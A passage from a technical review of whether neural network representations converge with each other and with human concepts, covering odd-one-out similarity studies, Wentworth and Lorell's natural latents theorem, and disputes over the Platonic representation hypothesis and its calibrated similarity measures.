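A sample of 13 models is too small for the first result to contradict the second. Lower values of L are better, so if efficiency helped, the correlation would be negative, as it was. The usual 95% confidence interval for r = −0.20 with 13 models runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. This range includes −0.52, a correlation as strong as the one in the larger study, but also zero and a moderate correlation in the wrong direction, so the small study is weak evidence either way.

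The two measures also have almost nothing in common except that both draw on the information bottleneck. Optimality rewards information about the next token. L has no such target and depends instead on how tightly the vectors for a list of nouns cluster, and possibly on how long those vectors are. Across the 13 models, L seems to vary with model family more than with ability. All four Gemma models scored between 2.26 and 2.47, although their exam results ranged from 37% to 72%, and the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored 1.32 and 1.35.

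One measure could therefore plausibly predict performance even if the other didn't. Testing this would require calculating both for the same models and comparing how well each predicts performance on the same benchmarks.

### Judging which image is the odd one out

Names and category labels capture only part of how people organise things. A more detailed method shows someone three images, say a robin, an eagle and a trout, and asks which is the odd one out. The choice reveals which two seem most similar, without requiring a name for what they share. From many such choices, researchers can estimate a similarity s for every pair of images, usually by assuming that the probability of picking a given pair as the most similar is

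e^s(pair) / (sum of e^s over the three pairs)

If the two birds have a similarity of 2 to each other and 1 to the trout, people should pick the trout as the odd one out 58% of the time. Since people often disagree, even a perfect model of their average judgements can't predict every choice.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner and colleagues used this task to compare people with an image classifier. The human data were about 4.7 million choices among 1,854 kinds of objects. The researchers simulated the network's choices by treating the two images with the most similar representations as the matching pair. They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain each set of choices, and found around 70 for the network, close to the number for people.

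Some of the network's dimensions seemed to correspond to categories like animals or food, but visual properties such as colour, texture and shape played a much larger role than they did for people, whose choices depended mostly on what the objects were. As with single units, looking only at the images that score highest on a dimension can be misleading. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret from those images, but direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences.

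A network can be trained to represent similarities between images more as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one vision model's representations until the model predicted well which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. They then used this model to pick the odd one out in a large number of image triplets that no person had seen, and trained other vision models to reproduce its choices.

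The retrained models agreed better with people, both on broad distinctions like animals and vehicles and on fine ones within a category. They also did better on several ordinary machine learning tasks, including some with images unlike their training data. This gives the concept view some support, because it suggests that human ways of grouping things are also useful to a network. But the models learned this structure only when the loss function rewarded it, as the code view would predict. Their original training had not produced it, although it had made them good at recognising objects.

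## When two different codes can be translated into each other

A network can group things differently from people and still contain the information needed to work out the human groups. An injective layer always contains this information, because its activations determine every property of the input. But a learner that compresses its input may have discarded information that someone else's concept depends on. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies a kind of concept that is preserved by any compression that still lets the learner explain how different parts of the world are related.

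### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose that Alice and Bob see data in two parts, X1 and X2, such as two photographs of the same object. They make the same predictions, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible pair of photographs. But each of them explains the photographs with a latent, a variable that they infer and don't observe directly, and their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever Bob's latent is. The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

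- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that links the two parts.
- Redundancy: each part alone nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε for some small ε.

A natural latent meets both conditions. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas each contain a huge number of molecules, either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is redundant. If the chunks also aren't too close together, then given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one provide practically no information about the other, so the temperature also mediates between them.

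Suppose both photographs show the object's shape (square or circle), and each has its own background (light or dark). The shape and the two backgrounds are independent fair bits.

| Latent | Does it mediate? | Does each photograph determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes |
| Shape and first background | Yes | No |
| First background | No | No |
| A constant | No | Yes |

Of these, only the shape is natural.

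### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let M be Bob's latent, which mediates, and Λ Alice's, which is redundant. If both conditions hold exactly, the argument is short:

1. Each part determines Λ, so there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).
2. Given M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too.
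3. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. So M leaves only one possible value for Λ, and H(Λ|M) = 0.

In the gas example, Bob might have no notion of temperature and instead use a list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one chunk. His list mediates because it leaves no uncertainty about that chunk, and Alice can calculate the temperature from it.

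Redundancy is also necessary if every latent Bob might choose has to determine Alice's. Bob could choose X1 or X2, since each mediates, so each must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. When both latents are natural, each determines the other. Otherwise the translation may work in only one direction, as with Bob's list, which contains far more than the temperature.

With errors, the result becomes

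H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

The first term on the right is the dependence that Bob's latent does not explain, and the other two are the redundancy errors of Alice's latent. If Λ is the shape in the first photograph, and the second photograph shows the wrong shape 1% of the time, the redundancy errors are 0 and 0.081 bits. A latent that mediates perfectly then leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If the second photograph is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits, almost half of the one bit of information in Λ.

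Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case, in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so knowing the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits.

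### Redundancy in the world and redundancy among units

The redundancy in this theorem is across parts of the world, such as two photographs, and it doesn't imply any redundancy across the units of a network. Suppose Bob's latent consists of two units, one that outputs the first background and one that outputs shape XOR first background. Together they determine the first photograph, so they mediate, and the XOR of the two units gives the shape. But neither unit alone provides any information about the shape. Both photographs show the shape, yet its average redundancy r̄ among Bob's units is 0 and its average vulnerability v̄ is 2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a network to have a unit, or even a direction, for each natural latent.

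Redundancy in the world can still cause redundancy among units if different units receive different parts of the input. If one group of units receives only the first photograph, another receives only the second, and both preserve the shape, the layer can lose either group without losing the shape. Ramesh and colleagues' finding that images are highly redundant may matter for this reason. Later layers can keep both copies, merge them or scramble them, depending on training.

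One could also apply the theorem inside a network, with two groups of units in place of the photographs. Any variable that explains all the dependence between the groups would then determine whatever someone can read from either group alone. But this result would be about the activations, and what the groups share could be any mixture of input properties.

The theorem's strict redundancy also can't settle how to define redundancy among units. It requires a variable that one can compute from either part, which information theorists call common information. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that a redundancy measure based on common information can't always give a nonnegative partial information decomposition.

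### How realistic the assumptions are

People and networks don't make exactly the same predictions, and similar predictions aren't always enough for the theorem to hold, which limits its usefulness. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows this with a channel that transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^−50, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. Yet Alice has a natural latent with a million bits, and Bob has one with none.

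The post also describes a partial fix. For the same two agents, it constructs other latents whose implications for the data differ by only about 100 bits on average. It proves a general bound for such latents, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. Some readers replied that natural latents perhaps should be this sensitive, since one decisive experiment can rightly change scientists' concepts.

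Another problem is that a natural latent may not exist. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of a copied bit that noise replaces with a random bit 1% of the time. The mutual information between the original and the copy is still 0.955 bits, but the largest variable that each alone fully determines falls from 1 bit to 0.

Approximate natural latents can have a minimum error. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures redundancy error as the information the second part adds about the latent once the first is known, I(Λ;X2|X1), which is more lenient than Wentworth and Lorell's measure. If the parts are two equally long series of flips of the same coin, the coin's exact bias mediates perfectly, but the second series always adds about half a bit about the bias, however long both series are. With 1,000 flips per series and all biases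 equally likely, this is small compared with the roughly 4.4 bits that one series provides. By the stricter measure, H(Λ|X1), the error is infinite, because the bias is a real number and no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

Rounding helps only partly. If Alice rounds the temperature of the gas coarsely, almost any chunk determines the rounded value, but the chunks are still correlated through finer differences in temperature. If she rounds it very finely, different chunks give different last digits. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a natural latent in the lenient sense always implies one in the strict sense, but their forum post on *Natural Latents* now reports a fatal flaw in the proof and describes the problem as open.

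However, coarse rounding is good enough for translation, because the proof only needs Alice's latent to be redundant and Bob's to mediate. This makes the theorem more relevant to everyday concepts. Suppose two cameras in opposite corners of a room show the front and the back of an elephant. Either image alone makes it nearly certain that there is an elephant. The elephant's presence isn't a natural latent, because its position and posture also link the images. But any latent that accounts for all these links must determine whether there is an elephant.

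The same is true of odd groupings such as "elephant or grand piano", which is about as redundant as "elephant", so the theorem doesn't single out the groups that people have words for. It also guarantees nothing about things that few observations reveal, such as whether someone is sincere. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore a further empirical claim. It holds that most human concepts summarise information that is relevant far away, and that many kinds of mind converge on them.

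A translation may exist that nobody can find. For example, if Bob encrypts his list of molecules, the encrypted list may contain practically no usable information about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. With a trained network, one would first have to find a variable that mediates between parts of the data, and there may not be one. A network can classify leopards without accounting for why two photographs have the same background. In the forum discussion, one of the theorem's authors warns that anyone trying to apply the theorem directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

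### Do networks converge on one representation?

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a network's concepts and a person's could in principle have no faithful mapping between them, but that this is unlikely in practice. Wentworth and Lorell likewise think that concepts mostly converge, citing comparisons between networks as part of their evidence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

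One test uses captioned pictures, with a vision model processing the pictures and a language model processing the captions. For each picture, one finds the k other pictures with the nearest representations, does the same for its caption, and counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. It puts each model's similarities in a table, centres both tables, and computes the cosine between them. Agreement seemed to rise with scale by this measure too.

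Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width. If two models with d units each output independent random numbers for n inputs, their CKA is roughly d/(d + n), which is about 0.9 when d is eight times n. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary along fewer directions. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. The second reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper model has more chances of a good match.

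To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then took a threshold τ that shuffled pairs exceed at most 5% of the time, and calculated

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ)/(1 − τ))

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. For each measure, they correlated the score with the capability of the language model:

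| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the representations remain after rotating them to fit as closely as possible. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They regard their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not proof against it.

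Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The threshold for the best of many layer pairs rises with the number of directions in which a model's activations vary, so the correction can reduce larger models' scores more. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of CKA's trend with model size. They consider global convergence an open question.

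The evidence from neighbours is also disputed. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap collapses when many more inputs are tested but k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. They inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.01% of 102,400. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable. So two models may both place a picture of an elephant near other elephants but differ in which of a thousand elephants is closest.

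*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) looks for global agreement that doesn't depend on exact distances. It links all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length, and finds that the trees of different models also converge. But such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues checked, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the measure mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

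Shuffling also can't rule out every uninteresting cause of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models with similar architectures respond alike to the same text, and shuffling the text would destroy this similarity even though it doesn't come from training. The study concludes that training makes models less alike, but its CKA results don't show how training affects neighbours. Similarity between untrained models is also less of a problem when comparing pictures with captions, because an untrained network has no obvious way to relate pixels to words.

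### What similarity scores miss

Two representations can get low scores on these measures even when each can be translated exactly into the other, if the translation isn't simple. For example, the earlier two-unit network outputs shape and shape XOR colour, and another network might output shape and colour. Each representation determines the other exactly, but their CKA is 0.5, the lowest value possible however the four pictures are matched between the networks. With k = 2, they share half of their nearest neighbours, while matching the pictures at random would give two-thirds on average.

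Two codes can also differ despite a high score. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't affect CKA or neighbour overlap, so neither measure shows whether information is in single units or spread across many. Neighbour overlap also stays the same if all distances change in a way that preserves their order. If it compares only a few neighbours, it reveals little about larger categories. For example, one model might place birds next to fish and another might place them next to mammals, even though the robin's nearest neighbour is the sparrow in both.

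Two representations can also align without being about the same thing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the conclusion that they reflect a deeper reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, similarity might reflect accidental correlations. It recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

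### Convergence with people

Networks could converge with one another without converging with people. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found are the clearest sign of this risk, because several architectures shared them but people can't see them.

The data are another reason for caution, because people choose what to photograph and which details to mention in a caption. If pictures and captions produce similar neighbours, this may partly reflect those choices and not just the structure of the world. That would make some convergence with people more likely, but it wouldn't show that any capable learner would develop the same code.

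There is also some evidence from brains. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, review work in which networks trained to recognise objects predicted a substantial part of the explainable variation in a visual area of macaque brains. Earlier layers were best at predicting earlier visual areas. But predicting neurons from activations doesn't mean that the brain and the network sort objects into the same categories. When Shani and colleagues compared models' categories directly with human ones, larger models matched them no better than smaller models did in English.

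### From compression to real structure

Dittrich and Kinne attribute the convergence of brains and networks to a shared pressure to compress. Suppose a method that recognises cows by their shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that recognises them by the grass around them. On farms, the grass method works and needs fewer bits. But on beaches, in barns and in other places where grass misleads, the learner needs extra bits to correct its mistakes, say 50 for each kind of place. After 20 kinds of place, the two methods need the same number of bits, and after that the shape method needs fewer. Dittrich and Kinne call the growing number of extra bits an exception tax. They predict that beyond some crossover point, efficient learners will favour relationships that remain stable when conditions change.

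They note that compression alone can produce "compact fictions" instead of the truth. The stable relationships match the world's causes only if the learner experiences many changes of the right kind, including interventions, and if the causes are roughly modular, so that one can change while the others stay the same. For example, if a network only ever sees cows on grass, nothing in its training favors recognizing cows by their shape over recognizing them by the grass.

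Dittrich and Kinne also describe a simpler explanation, that brains and networks are alike because they receive similar images, solve similar tasks and have similar architectures. They propose to test the two accounts by keeping the data and architecture fixed and varying which changes of conditions a network encounters during training. If the simpler explanation is right, accuracy on familiar images should account for most of the network's similarity to brains. Under their own account, experience with the kinds of change that animals encounter should increase that similarity further.

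Wentworth and Lorell make a related argument that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. In the example with two photographs, the information bottleneck also yields the shape, which is the most compressed version of the first photograph that keeps everything relevant to the second. But they offer this only as an intuition about what many systems will do, and a network trained for another purpose may have no such bottleneck.

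Real structure also differs from human concepts. Some stable relationships have no name, perhaps including those that AlphaFold2 uses to predict protein structures. Some human concepts depend more on people's purposes than on the causes of what they describe. Whether a plant is a weed, for instance, depends on what someone wants to grow, so a learner that studied only plants could model them very well without that category.
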